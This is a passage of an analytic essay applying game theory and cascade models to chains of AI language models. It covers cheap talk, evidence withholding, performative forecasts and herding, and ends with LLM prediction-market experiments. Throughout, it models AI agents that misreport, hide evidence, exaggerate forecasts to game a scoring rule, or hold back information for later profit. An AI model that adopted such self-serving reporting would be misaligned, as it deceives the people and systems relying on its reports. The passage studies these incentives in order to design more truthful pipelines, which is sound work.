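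The last model's mean squared error is 0.031 in the two-interval equilibrium, compared with 0.083 if it learns nothing. The vagueness also hurts the first model, whose expected loss equals the last model's error plus b², so it would be better off if it could commit to telling the truth. As Wolitzky notes, there is also always an equilibrium in which the messages carry no information and the reader ignores them. This is the only kind of equilibrium when the sender's goal is the highest possible number whatever the facts, as it is for the second model in the ship-date chain.

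### Passing a claim through intermediaries

A chain may also have other models between the two. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) prove in *Hierarchical cheap talk* that, in equilibria where nobody randomises, these intermediaries can't improve transmission and their order makes no difference.

When nobody randomises, the first model can predict which final decision each of its messages leads to. It therefore faces the same choice as if it sent messages directly to the last model, so its intervals must also be an equilibrium without the intermediary. The only added condition is that, after receiving each message, the intermediary must prefer the decision that follows from relaying it to any other decision it could bring about. This condition depends on the intermediary's bias and the available decisions, but not on its place in the chain.

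In the example, the available decisions are 0.15 and 0.65. An intermediary with a bias of +0.2 that receives "low" expects θ to be 0.15 on average, so its ideal decision is 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it passes on "low". With a bias of +0.3, its ideal decision would be 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it would send "high" instead. The last model would expect this and ignore the message. An intermediary with a bias between −0.25 and +0.25 does no harm here, even though its bias may be more than twice the first model's.

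Ambrus and colleagues show that both conclusions fail when agents randomise. Suppose the first model has a bias of +0.3, which is too large for it to convey anything directly, and the intermediary has a bias of −0.1. Formulas in *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2011) give the following equilibrium:

- The first model says "low" if θ is below 0.2 and "high" otherwise.
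- The intermediary always relays "low", but changes "high" to "low" three times in eight.
- The last model chooses 0.4 after "low" and 0.6 after "high".

When the intermediary receives "high", its expected value of θ is 0.6 and its ideal decision is 0.5. The two possible decisions therefore give it the same expected payoff, so it can randomise between reporting "high" and "low". This distortion also makes the first model more candid. Because some "low" messages started out as "high", the last model responds to "low" with 0.4 instead of 0.1, and the first model has less reason to hide that the project needs little. The last model's mean squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.073, so removing the intermediary because it misreports would make the decision slightly worse.

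Order matters here as well, since no information gets through if the two models swap places. An intermediary with a bias of +0.3 would turn "low" into "high" too often for either word to be informative. *Communication via a strategic mediator* (Ivanov, 2010) proves a more general result in favour of intermediaries: whatever the expert's bias, some self-interested mediator serves the decision maker as well as the best neutral one.

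Ambrus and colleagues argue that slight uncertainty about an intermediary's bias has the same effect as randomising in exactly the right proportion, which may seem an odd thing for an indifferent intermediary to do. If the other models have only the information that its bias is close to −0.1, then an intermediary with a bias slightly below some threshold always changes "high" to "low", one with a bias slightly above it never does, and the other models can't predict which they will get.

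The layout of the chain matters too. In another example from the appendix, the first model has a bias of +0.1 and two intermediaries each have a bias of +0.8. In a single line, either intermediary would block all information. But if the first model writes to both at once, and both report to the last model, the two-interval equilibrium still exists. When their reports disagree, the last model can assume that θ is 0 and give the project nothing, which is the worst outcome for either intermediary. This only deters an intermediary from lying alone, and two copies of one model with the same prompt might well change their reports together.

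### Deciding in advance what to reveal

A system prompt that the other models can read might fix in advance what a model will disclose. Bayesian persuasion covers this setting, as it did Alice's first report in the market game. *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (Mahzoon, 2022) extends it to a chain in which only the first agent sees the evidence. Each later agent knows the disclosure rules chosen before it and can make the information it receives less precise, but can't add to it.

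Mahzoon proves that every equilibrium outcome can also arise when only the first agent conceals anything. If a later agent would blur the message, the first agent can send the blurred version instead. The later agents then have fewer options, but the outcome they chose before is still among them, so they pass the message on unchanged. In a transcript of this chain, every intermediary would relay the message faithfully, although their preferences had determined what the first agent sent.

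Suppose, for example, that a product is ready with probability 0.6, and the last model launches it if it estimates that probability to be above 0.5. The first model observes whether the product is ready but always prefers a delay. If it reports directly to the last model, its best rule is to recommend delay every time the product is unready and two-thirds of the time when it is ready. After a recommendation to delay, the last model's estimate is exactly 0.5, and the theory assumes that it follows the recommendation when indifferent. The last model therefore delays a ready product in 40% of all cases.

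If the chain also includes an intermediary that favours launching and would delay only if the probability of readiness were 0.20 or less, the intermediary would suppress the recommendation above, because the last model launches when it receives no recommendation to delay. The first model, which is biased towards delay, therefore has to be more honest. To make "delay" more credible, it recommends delay for only one ready product in six, and the last model now delays a ready product in just 10% of all cases.

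Reversing the order removes the benefit. Suppose the model that favours launching has the evidence and the model that always wants a delay comes second. The second model would stretch any bad news until it barely justified a delay, so the first does better by revealing nothing, and the product launches whatever its condition.

When the choice is between two options, as here, Mahzoon finds that a single pivotal agent determines how much information gets through, and that its position can determine whether any does. A decision maker who could choose the last intermediary would choose one that becomes pivotal. Mahzoon compares this to a president picking a vice president. In the launch example, the best choice is the intermediary most biased towards launching that would still delay a product certain to be unready. One that favoured launching even then would block all information, and two agents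 with sharply opposed preferences can do the same.

A separate paper with the same main title, *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion*, studies whom the first sender should try to persuade. It identifies two natural strategies, targeting the next agent up or the least persuadable agent in the chain, and finds that every equilibrium gives the same payoffs.

### Evidence that a model can withhold but not fake

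Suppose the first model in the budget example has a file that proves the value of θ. That model, and each later model that receives the file, can pass it on or stay silent. Squintani (2025) analyses this case in *Strategic Disclosure in Networks*.

With no intermediary, the last model can force full disclosure. If the first model has a bias of +0.2, the last model treats silence as proof that θ is 0, the worst case for the project. Silence can then only lower the project's share, so the first model always shows the file. Paul Milgrom made this argument in 1981.

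Squintani proves that in a chain, θ always reaches the last model if and only if all the other models are biased in the same direction relative to it. The size of the biases doesn't matter. Two models with biases of +0.2 and +5 pass on everything, because the same interpretation of silence deters both from withholding information. But if one is biased upward and the other downward, which Squintani calls a bias reversal, some values of θ never reach the last model.

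Suppose the first model has a bias of +0.2, the intermediary has a bias of −0.2, and the last model chooses 0.5 when it receives nothing.

The intermediary's preferred share is θ − 0.2. If θ is 0.7, withholding the file gives it exactly that share, 0.5. It withholds whenever 0.5 is closer to its preferred share than θ is, which is true for every θ between 0.5 and 0.9. The first model's preferred share is θ + 0.2, so it withholds every θ between 0.1 and 0.5. The last model therefore never receives θ when it is between 0.1 and 0.9. These hidden values average 0.5, so the last model is correct to choose 0.5 when it receives no file, and the strategies form an equilibrium.

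Changing how the last model interprets silence doesn't help. Whatever value it assigns to silence, a model that leans up gains by hiding values slightly below that, and a model that leans down gains by hiding values slightly above it. The last model would have to read silence as 0 to deter the model that leans up, and as 1 to deter the model that leans down. It can't do both, because it sees the same silence whichever model withheld the file. A tamper-proof record of who withheld the file would solve the problem in this example, since the last model could then read the first model's silence as 0 and the intermediary's as 1.

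Exactly equal and opposite biases are a special case with several equilibria. The last model can interpret silence as any value from 0.4 to 0.6, and the hidden range shifts with that value but is always 0.8 wide. When the biases are opposed but unequal, Squintani's formulas generally give a single equilibrium, and the hidden range is four times as wide as the smaller bias until the range covers everything.

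| Biases of the first model and the intermediary | Values of θ that never arrive | Last model's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 and +5 | none | 0 |
| +0.2 and −0.05 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.001 |
| +0.2 and −0.15 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.018 |
| +0.2 and −0.2 | 0.1 to 0.9 (symmetric equilibrium) | 0.043 |
| +0.3 and −0.3 | all | 0.083 |

When two opposed models are in a line, either can stop evidence from reaching the last model, so their opposition does not ensure disclosure. The last model misses whatever either of them prefers to hide. This withholding also hurts both of them on average because, as with cheap talk, each model's expected loss is the last model's error plus a constant. Both would therefore agree to full disclosure before learning θ, but once they know it, one of them often prefers to withhold evidence.

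Squintani also considers messages that get lost by accident. A missing file then no longer proves that a model withheld it, so even models biased in the same direction can hide a file without giving themselves away. Suppose both have a bias of +0.2 and each of the two hand-offs fails 1% of the time. Applying Bayes' rule, I get an equilibrium in which the models hide every θ below about 0.12. This hidden range shrinks to zero as the failure rate approaches zero, whereas the losses from a bias reversal remain.

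If any model might hold the evidence and any other might have to make the decision, the network with the fewest links that always delivers the evidence is a line of models arranged in order of bias. A network in which one hub relays messages between all the others, such as an AI workflow with a central coordinating model, cannot always deliver it once there are four or more models. For example, if four models are numbered from lowest bias to highest and model 1 is the hub, evidence from model 3 can reach model 2 only through model 1, and models 1 and 3 lean in opposite directions relative to model 2.

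### A forecaster whose forecast changes the outcome

A model with no preference about the decision can still gain from misreporting if later models act on its forecast. Suppose the first model reports a probability p that a product will ship on time, and later models assign more engineers to projects with good prospects. After the report, the true probability is

f(p) = 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5).

Researchers call forecasts like this performative. Oesterheld and colleagues treat a report as honest if the forecaster still believes it after accounting for its effect, so that f(p) = p. Here the only such report is 0.5.

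The expected Brier penalty is f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p². At 0.5 it is 0.25. If the model reports 1.0, the true probability becomes 0.9 and the penalty is only 0.10. The model itself believes this report is too high, but the report has made the event easier to predict. The penalty simplifies to 0.25 − 0.6(p − 0.5)², so the honest report of 0.5 has the highest penalty. Reporting 0 also gives a penalty of 0.10, so a forecaster that cares only about its score would be as willing to deprive the project of engineers as to rescue it.

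Weaker influence can make honesty optimal in this example. If α replaces the 0.8 in the formula, the penalty becomes 0.25 + (1 − 2α)(p − 0.5)², and 0.5 is the best report as long as α is below one half. But this depends on the honest report being exactly 0.5. If the honest report is instead 0.7 and α is only 0.2, the best report is 0.767, which makes the true probability 0.713. When the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, it exceeds the true probability by α(p − 0.5), so the forecaster exaggerates by reporting a probability farther from 0.5 than the true one.

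Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases are the norm. For a broad class of randomly drawn smooth relationships between report and outcome, the probability that an honest report strictly between the extremes is optimal is zero. In their simulations of forecasts over five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities was 0.10 across 948 random relationships.

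Several different reports can also be honest. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be correct if published, with expected Brier penalties of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A forecaster minimizing its expected penalty would avoid 0.6 and be indifferent between 0.1 and 0.9. Either choice would pass a test for strategic distortion because the report matches the forecaster's belief, even though the forecaster would be choosing whether a run was likely.

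Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. For yes-or-no events whose response to the forecast is limited, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best report as close to honesty as desired, but these rules must penalize errors near some probabilities exponentially more than errors near others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best report that close to honesty. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of rules that deters manipulation in a model of yes-or-no forecasts.

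Oesterheld and colleagues find it more promising to change what the forecaster optimises. In one method, the forecaster optimises each new forecast to match the outcomes that the previous forecast produced, ignoring the new forecast's own effect. Starting from 1.0 in the ship-date example, the reports would be 0.9, 0.82, 0.756 and so on, approaching 0.5.

Some forecasters can also influence the outcome directly. For example, a coding model might estimate whether a task will succeed and then carry it out. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, study two traders who bet in turn under a market scoring rule and then each vote 0 or 1. The outcome is the average of their votes.

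Suppose a market under the quadratic rule starts at 0.50 and Alice raises the price to 0.75. She now profits from voting 1 whatever her evidence says. Bob can move the price to 1 and also vote 1, which earns him 0.0625. Voting 0 and moving the price to 0.50 would earn him the same, so 0.75 is the highest price at which he will still cooperate. Alice earns 0.1875. The final forecast is perfectly accurate, but it reflects a deal between the traders instead of what either knew. Chakraborty and Das show that Alice stops setting such a predetermined price only if Bob is sufficiently likely not to trade. In one example, that probability has to exceed about 95%.

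### Where a language-model pipeline may depart from the theory

All the chain results above assume that the agents know, or very nearly know, one another's biases. A company can show each model the others' prompts, but it may not know what biases training has given them. One model of unknown bias is enough to recreate the problem of the opposed pair. Suppose a single model holds the file on θ and is equally likely to have a bias of +0.2 or −0.2. In the symmetric equilibrium, it withholds values between 0.1 and 0.5 if its bias is +0.2, and between 0.5 and 0.9 if its bias is −0.2, so the last model receives nothing 40% of the time. Squintani leaves open how best to connect agents whose biases are private.

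Cheap talk can still be informative when biases are uncertain. Redlicki (2015), in *Word of Mouth when Talk is Cheap*, studies how news of a product passes along a chain of enthusiasts and sceptics. They can relay the news truthfully if the two types' preferences are close enough, although there are also equilibria in which some of the talk is meaningless.

The theory also assumes that readers discount messages correctly, but people don't always behave this way. In the experiment in *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2019), senders revealed more than the theory predicts in the early rounds of direct talk, and less than it predicts when they spoke through a mediator. Mediation still produced a moderate gain.

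A language model that accepts the number it receives would depart further from the theory, but its estimate would not always be worse. If the first model has a bias of +0.1, its best response to such a model is to report θ + 0.1, or 1 when that would exceed 1. The last model's mean squared error is then about 0.009, less than a third of the error in the two-interval equilibrium, because a precise but exaggerated report introduces less error than a vague one. When the bias exceeds roughly a third, the last model would do better to ignore the message.

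The assumption a designer can most easily change is what later models can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two main traditions, one in which agents can withhold information but not lie and another in which lying is free, and studies the cases in between. An authenticated test log fits the first tradition, and a probability reported without evidence fits the second. A quotation from a document falls between them, because a later model could look it up but may not. For a single model with a bias of +0.2, moving from unsupported claims to verifiable evidence cuts the last model's mean squared error from 0.061 to zero. That gain depends on someone being able to authenticate the evidence, because a test log that the first model can fabricate and nobody checks is no more credible than an unsupported claim.

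## Theory: herding and information cascades

A chain can lose most of its evidence even when each model's only goal is accuracy and none gains by misleading the others. This happens when each model passes on a message too coarse to convey what it knows, such as a yes or no. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently explain the mechanism.

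### How two matching answers lock in the rest

Suppose the ship-date chain has the same prior of 0.50 and 70% signals as before, but many more models. Each model sees all earlier answers but not the signals behind them, answers yes or no, and gains only if its own answer is right. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own signal.

1. The first model follows its signal, so its answer reveals the signal.
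2. If the second model's signal agrees, it gives the same answer. If not, the two signals cancel out and it follows its own. Either way, its answer also reveals its signal.
3. If both said yes, the third model starts from 0.845. An unfavourable signal would lower this only to 0.70, so it says yes whatever its signal.
4. The fourth model knows that the third would have said yes in any case. It learns nothing from that answer, faces the same choice and also says yes, as does every model after it.

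If the first two models agree, the chain is in an information cascade from the third model onwards. If they disagree, their signals cancel and the third model is in the same position as the first. Two models starting from a tie are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09, so they agree 58% of the time. Nearly 99% of chains are therefore in a cascade after ten models. A cascade is wrong with probability 0.09/0.58, or 15.5%, however long the chain runs.

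The rate of wrong cascades depends on how ties are broken. Banerjee also has undecided agents follow their own signals, but Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch have them toss a coin. When the second model agrees with the first, the third then has no way to distinguish supporting evidence from a coin toss that happened to match, and their formula gives a wrong cascade 24.7% of the time.

Banerjee illustrates the problem with two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better. Of 100 diners, 99 have signals favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first. The second diner's signal cancels the first's, so she relies on the prior and chooses A, and everyone else follows. If the second diner had followed her own signal, the third would have chosen B, and so would the rest.

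A cascade is easy to break because it rests on so little evidence. In the ship-date chain, one unfavourable signal shown to every model lowers the estimate from 0.845 to 0.70, and the next model's own signal matters again. A model late in the chain whose signals are right 90% of the time would also go against the cascade if its signal were unfavourable.

Making the first model more accurate can make the whole chain less accurate. If the first model's signals are right 71% of the time and the other models' signals 70%, the second model defers to the first even when its own signal disagrees. The whole chain then relies on one signal and is wrong 29% of the time. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) mention an old remedy in their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. Judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in order from least to most senior.

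### What the hand-off can express

If the models pass on full probabilities, no cascade starts, because the estimate reflects every signal. A chain of eleven ends on the wrong side of 0.50 only if at least six signals are wrong, which happens about 8% of the time.

| Models in the chain | Last answer wrong, yes-or-no hand-offs | Last estimate on the wrong side, full probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
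| 5 | 18.1% | 16.3% |
| 11 | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| 21 | 15.5% | 2.6% |

A yes-or-no chain of any length is therefore only slightly more reliable than five models that pool all their evidence. A model in such a chain may be reasoning correctly when it ignores its own evidence. But in a chain that passes probabilities, a model that receives an estimate of 0.70, has unfavourable evidence of its own and still reports 0.70 either made a mistake or has some motive besides accuracy.

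Many hand-offs fall between these two cases. The survey considers agents that can report only certain evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and are penalized by the squared distance between their report and the truth, so each reports the value nearest its belief. Adding more values can stop the chain from learning anything. Suppose the ship-date models, which could report only 0 (no) or 1 (yes), can now also report 0.5 ("not sure"). The first model believes either 0.70 or 0.30, depending on its signal, and 0.5 is the nearest value to both. It therefore reports 0.5 whatever its signal, which tells the next model nothing, and every later model does the same.

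With five available values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), a cascade starts only when one side leads by four signals, and 3.3% of cascades are wrong. With steps of 0.05, the lead has to be six signals, and 0.6% of cascades are wrong. These figures assume fairly strong signals. If each signal is right only 51% of the time, the survey finds that 49 values work no better than three. One signal then moves the estimate only from 0.50 to 0.51, so the nearest available value is still 0.50.

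The models in these examples see the whole history of reports. If each saw only the previous yes or no, the chain would do even worse. The second model would follow its own signal, for the reasons above. Its answer would then reflect only one signal, no stronger than the third model's, so the third would follow its own signal too. No model would use information from earlier ones, and the last answer would be wrong 30% of the time. Reporting a probability avoids this problem because one number summarises all the earlier signals.

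Cascades can form even when agents have an unlimited choice of reports, if only an exactly correct report is rewarded. In Banerjee's formal model, the options are all the points on a line, and only one is correct. A third agent that sees its two predecessors agree will follow them unless its own signal matches an earlier choice. It could reveal its signal by choosing a point slightly away from theirs, but a near miss gets no reward. A chain that passes on a suspected cause of a software bug may be closer to Banerjee's model than to a model in which agents pass on a probability.

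Cascades also depend on how strong a single signal can be. According to the survey, Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed that if signals can be arbitrarily strong, even agents limited to two choices eventually learn the truth, because some agent will always have enough evidence to contradict the crowd. But learning can be so slow that in practice it looks like a permanent cascade.

### Counting the same evidence twice

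The analysis so far assumes that readers know most answers in a cascade carry no information. A less careful reader who sees ten yes answers in a row might treat them as ten favourable signals and estimate a probability of 0.9998. The correct probability is 0.845, because only the first two answers were informative. The mistake also makes a wrong cascade much harder to break, because one opposing signal barely moves the estimate.

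Passing full probabilities doesn't prevent double counting. Suppose the first three models report 0.70, 0.845 and 0.927, and a fourth treats these as three separate pieces of evidence. It multiplies their odds and gets 161 to 1, or a probability of 0.994, before using its own signal. It should have started from 0.927. The first signal is part of all three reports and the second is part of two, so the fourth model has counted three signals as six.

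If every model does this, the weight of the first signal doubles with each further model. By the eleventh model, the first signal has been counted 512 times, as much as the other ten signals combined. The chain then ends on the wrong side about 29% of the time, usually with near certainty, compared with 8% for models that count correctly. Changing the payoffs would not help, because every model already reports its actual estimate. Handing over only the latest estimate does help, as does marking which evidence each report rests on.

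### Reporting to look well informed

A model may have a stronger incentive to appear competent than to be right. For example, a coordinating model might give more weight in future to models whose earlier reports proved accurate. Economists call this incentive a reputational motive, and it can turn herding into strategic distortion.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be an expert, whose signals are right 90% of the time, or a novice, whose signals are right half the time. The model has no information about which it is, so it assigns a 70% probability to its signal being right. It reports its signal, and the coordinator compares the report with the outcome. If the coordinator assumes that the report matches the signal, a correct report raises the probability that the model is an expert from 0.50 to 0.64, and an incorrect one lowers it to 0.17.

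If the model receives an estimate of 0.845 and has an unfavourable signal, it assigns a probability of 0.70 to the product shipping on time. Reporting the signal honestly gives it an expected reputation of 0.31, while claiming a favourable signal gives it 0.50, so it misreports. A coordinator that understands this learns nothing from the report. Honesty maximises the model's expected reputation only when the estimate received is between 0.30 and 0.70, which is also the range in which a model in the yes-or-no chain follows its own signal. The reputational motive therefore produces a cascade even though the model could have reported all its information.

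In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested this kind of reporting in the laboratory. As the theory predicts, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. They were also more truthful when evaluators assumed reports were always honest.

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein proposed a related explanation of herding in 1990. In their model, managers gain by convincing an employer that they are right. Some managers receive worthless signals, but nobody knows which managers these are. Able managers tend to receive the same signal, so agreeing with the previous manager makes both look able. Banerjee points out that their model can produce herding with only two agents, whereas in his own model two agents do as well as they can given what they observe.

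A contest instead gives models a reason to contradict earlier answers. Suppose ten models answer yes or no, and those that are right split a fixed prize equally. Nine have said yes, and the tenth has no evidence of its own and accepts the estimate of 0.845 that the answer is yes. If it says yes, it gets a tenth of the prize with probability 0.845, or 0.085 of the prize on average. If it says no, it gets the whole prize with probability 0.155. Saying no therefore wins more on average, even though the model's own estimate favors yes.

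When forecasters compete to give the closest estimate, the same pressure leads them to exaggerate how far their own evidence departs from the consensus. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, analyse reputation, contests and bias in a single framework that covers both herding and exaggeration. A workflow that keeps only the best of several answers is such a contest, unlike one that rewards each model for improving the estimate. In both the reputational and the contest examples, the distortion counts as strategic under the three-part test only if the evaluator or judge is a later model in the chain.

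### Leaning against the crowd

A model can also misreport to help later models. In the yes-or-no chain, suppose the first two models answer yes and the third has an unfavourable signal. The third model believes the answer is yes with probability 0.70, but saying yes would give later models no new information. If it always follows its own signal at this point, and the other models know this, its answer becomes informative. In a long chain, this policy reduces the share of wrong final answers after two matching answers from 15.5% to 10.3%.

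This makes the third model wrong 30% of the time instead of 15.5%, so a model rewarded only for its own answer wouldn't do it. But the company loses nothing from these extra errors if only the last answer in the chain counts.

The rule works only if the other models have been told about it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch assume that if an agent breaks with a cascade it should have followed, later agents act as though it had followed. Under that assumption, a third model that answered no on its own initiative would lose accuracy without helping the models after it.

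Lones Smith, Peter Sørensen and Jianrong Tian study forward-looking agents who lean against the more popular choice so that their successors learn more. This behaviour can meet all three parts of the test for strategic distortion, even though it is meant to help. A rule against all strategic distortion would therefore forbid some reports that improve the final estimate. Such reports are harder to justify when models pass probabilities, because an honest probability already gives successors all the evidence.

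*On Learning with Finite Memory* (2012) finds that forward-looking agents can still herd on the wrong answer in a model where each agent minimises the discounted sum of its own and all later agents' error probabilities. According to the survey, fully altruistic agents could do better, using even coarse choices to convey their evidence efficiently.

Overconfidence can have a similar effect without any strategy. A model that overrates its own signal is more likely to follow it when earlier models disagree, so later models can learn more from its answer. The survey cites work by Antonio Bernardo and Ivo Welch in which occasional overconfident "entrepreneurs" improve later decisions in this way.

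A company can get much of the same benefit by hiding the early models' answers from each other. Banerjee shows that people who don't yet know their places in line may all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. In the ship-date chain, if the first five models answer independently and every later model sees all the earlier answers, the share of wrong cascades falls from 15.5% to 9.9%. This makes the third, fourth and fifth models less accurate, but again that does no harm if only the last answer matters.

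### Do people behave this way?

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the cascade model in the laboratory in 1997. The experimenters chose one of two urns without telling participants which. One urn held two light balls and one dark, and the other held two dark and one light. Each participant privately saw one ball from the chosen urn, then publicly guessed which urn it was, and earned money for a correct guess. Each signal is right two-thirds of the time, so the theory predicts that a cascade starts after two matching guesses and is wrong in a fifth of cases. Cascades formed in 41 (73%) of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses made following the crowd rational.

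With two urns that mirror each other, someone who sides with the majority will usually make the same guesses as someone who uses Bayes' rule, so a cascade in the data doesn't show that people reasoned that way. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested the reasoning experimentally and found little support for Bayesian updating. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better. If people rely too heavily on their own evidence, real cascades should be rarer than the theory predicts and easier to break, which would be good for the group.

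However, the survey also cites field experiments in which professional investors at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals. Incentives also affect herding. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the basic experiment and also observed substantial cascades in a setting that rewarded participants whose reports conformed to other people's.

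Cascades and herds are hard to tell apart because the choices can look identical. In a herd, everyone makes the same choice, but a strong enough private signal could still change somebody's mind, whereas in a cascade no signal an agent might receive would do so. To distinguish the two, Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, measured participants' beliefs as well as their choices and gave them signals that could take a continuous range of strengths.

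### When many agents consult the same AI

The standard model gives every agent an independent signal, so it poorly describes people or models that consult the same AI system. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) instead assumes that some agents observe one common AI signal while the rest have independent signals. Nobody can see which kind of agent made an earlier choice.

When several agents rely on the same AI signal, they may all repeat its error, which makes a run of identical choices more likely. But rational later agents know that such a run may come from a single signal, so they discount it. This delays the cascade and allows more independent evidence to accumulate before it starts.

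When the AI is less accurate than the independent signals, its effect on wrong cascades depends on how undecided agents break ties. If they follow their own signals, the AI makes wrong cascades more likely, however few agents use it. If they toss a coin, wrong cascades become rarer when a small share of agents use the AI, but more common when more than half do.

If the AI is accurate enough, the group becomes exactly as reliable as the AI. With independent signals that are right 70% of the time, the threshold is again 0.845, the accuracy of two matching signals. The agents' choices eventually reveal the AI's signal, and above this threshold that signal alone is enough to start a cascade. An AI that is right 90% of the time therefore leaves the group wrong 10% of the time, and the share of agents who use it affects only how quickly its signal is revealed.

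A slightly more accurate AI can make the group worse, because the group can correct the AI only below the threshold. In Wang's example with a tenth of agents using the AI, the probability of a wrong cascade jumps by 0.038 as the AI's accuracy crosses 0.845. The AI's accuracy must then rise by another 0.038 to bring that probability back to its earlier level. This assumes that agents discount repeated answers correctly. Agents that double count them would be harmed by the common signal without the caution that offsets the harm.

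*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2024) applied cascade theory to sequences of language models. Each agent combines a language model, which turns a text into a simple observation, with a separate Bayesian program, which updates the estimate and chooses an action. Jain and Krishnamurthy proved that such a sequence forms a cascade in finite time, even if the agents share a limited number of private observations. They also modelled double counting, which they call "data incest".

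To delay herding, Jain and Krishnamurthy have agents decide at each step whether to share their private observations. Sharing improves later estimates but reduces privacy. Under certain assumptions, the best policy is to switch between sharing and not sharing when the current estimate crosses a threshold. They illustrate the method on hate-speech detection and product reviews, using models including Llama, Mistral and ChatGPT. A Bayesian program does the updating, so the proof of herding doesn't cover a language model that weighs the earlier answers itself.

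## Experiments: models that trade on one shared probability

Under a market scoring rule, a model with one turn does best to report honestly, while a model with several turns may gain by withholding information at first. Galanis comes closest to testing this on language models. Three models at a time trade in a prediction market whose price is the shared estimate. Each has private evidence, and in the longer markets each gets two or three turns. Galanis recorded the models' messages to one another and their private writing.

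### How the markets work

Every market is about whether a company's quarterly profits will exceed 1 million. The answer depends on three facts: whether sales exceeded 1 million in country A, in country B and in country C. Each fact is equally likely to be true or false, independently of the others. All the traders know how the facts determine the answer and which facts each trader has seen. Their combined evidence is always enough to determine the answer.

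The traders move in a fixed order, buying or selling shares that pay £1 if the answer is yes, or shares that pay £1 if it is no. The logarithmic market scoring rule determines their profits, with natural logarithms and the scaling constant b set to £100. A language model retains nothing between turns, so Galanis's program writes a new prompt each time, with the past trades and comments, the trader's own earlier notes and a list of how far various trades would move the price. The model replies with a trade and a private note for its later prompts. In about half the markets it also posts a public comment.

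Galanis varied five things:

- the information structure, meaning who sees which facts and how the facts determine the answer (four versions)
- the length of the market (3, 6 or 9 rounds, so one, two or three turns each)
- the objective in the prompt (maximise the payoff from this round only, or from all rounds)
- whether traders could post public comments
- the starting price (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7)

That makes 144 configurations. Each of twelve teams played every configuration at least once in January 2026, for a total of 1,772 markets, including 44 extra ones caused by a coding error. Eight teams consisted of three copies of one model, and four mixed different models. The models ranged from gemma3:4b, small enough to run locally, to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

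### What the traders have to work out

In the easy structure, the answer is yes if at least two of the facts A, B and C are true. All three are true, and each trader sees one. Trader 1 sees that A is true, which leaves a three-in-four chance that B or C is true, so an honest trader 1 moves the price to 0.75. If A were false, it would have moved the price to 0.25. Trader 2 can therefore infer from the price that A is true, and since it has seen that B is true, it moves the price to 1.

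In the very hard structure, the answer is yes if exactly two facts are true, and each trader sees two of them. All three are again true, so the right answer is no. Honest traders who reason perfectly would proceed as follows:

1. Trader 1 sees that B and C are true but doesn't know A, so it sets the price at 0.50. It would have set 0 if B and C were both false, so everyone learns that at least one of them is true.
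2. Trader 2 sees that A and C are true and leaves the price at 0.50. If C were false, B would have to be true, and trader 2 could have settled the answer from A. Everyone therefore learns that C is true.
3. Trader 3 sees that A and B are true and has now inferred C. It moves the price to 0.

Trader 2 conveys the decisive fact by leaving the price unchanged. This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle in which people work out the colour of their own hats from others' failure to name theirs. Each model could describe the puzzle fairly accurately when asked about it separately, but Galanis found no sign in the traders' messages that any of them had recognised it.

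In the other two structures, each trader sees one fact, and the answer is yes only if all three are true. All three are true in the hard structure, and the honest prices are 0.25, 0.50 and 1. In the medium structure, C is false. Trader 3 sees C, so it can determine the answer from that fact alone.

### When holding back would pay

Traders that plan ahead have a reason to hold back even in the easy structure. Suppose a six-round market starts at 0.50, and traders 2 and 3 report honestly on their first turns. If trader 1 immediately moves the price to its belief, it expects to earn £13. Suppose instead that it leaves the price alone, and the others know they can infer nothing about A from this. B and C disagree half the time, and trader 3 then leaves the price at 0.50. In that case A determines the answer, so trader 1 moves the price to 1 or 0 and earns £69. Waiting therefore earns trader 1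 £35 on average, nearly three times as much as reporting its belief immediately.

In a three-round market, a trader has no second turn to wait for, so it does best by reporting honestly. A trader that followed its incentives would hold back information only in the longer markets.

The final price would be right either way, so its accuracy is little evidence of whether traders distorted their reports on the way there. Galanis predicted that the prompt's objective would make no difference to accuracy, based on a theorem by the economist Michael Ostrovsky. Ostrovsky proved that for "separable" questions, the price approaches the truth in every equilibrium if trading continues indefinitely. Roughly, a question is separable if traders with different evidence can't all get stuck at the same uninformative price, as the two agents did in the example of false consensus. All four structures meet this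 condition.

### How accurate the prices were

The median market gave the correct answer a probability close to 1 in the easy and medium structures, 0.73 in the hard one and 0.50 in the very hard one. In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with models that were then at the frontier: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

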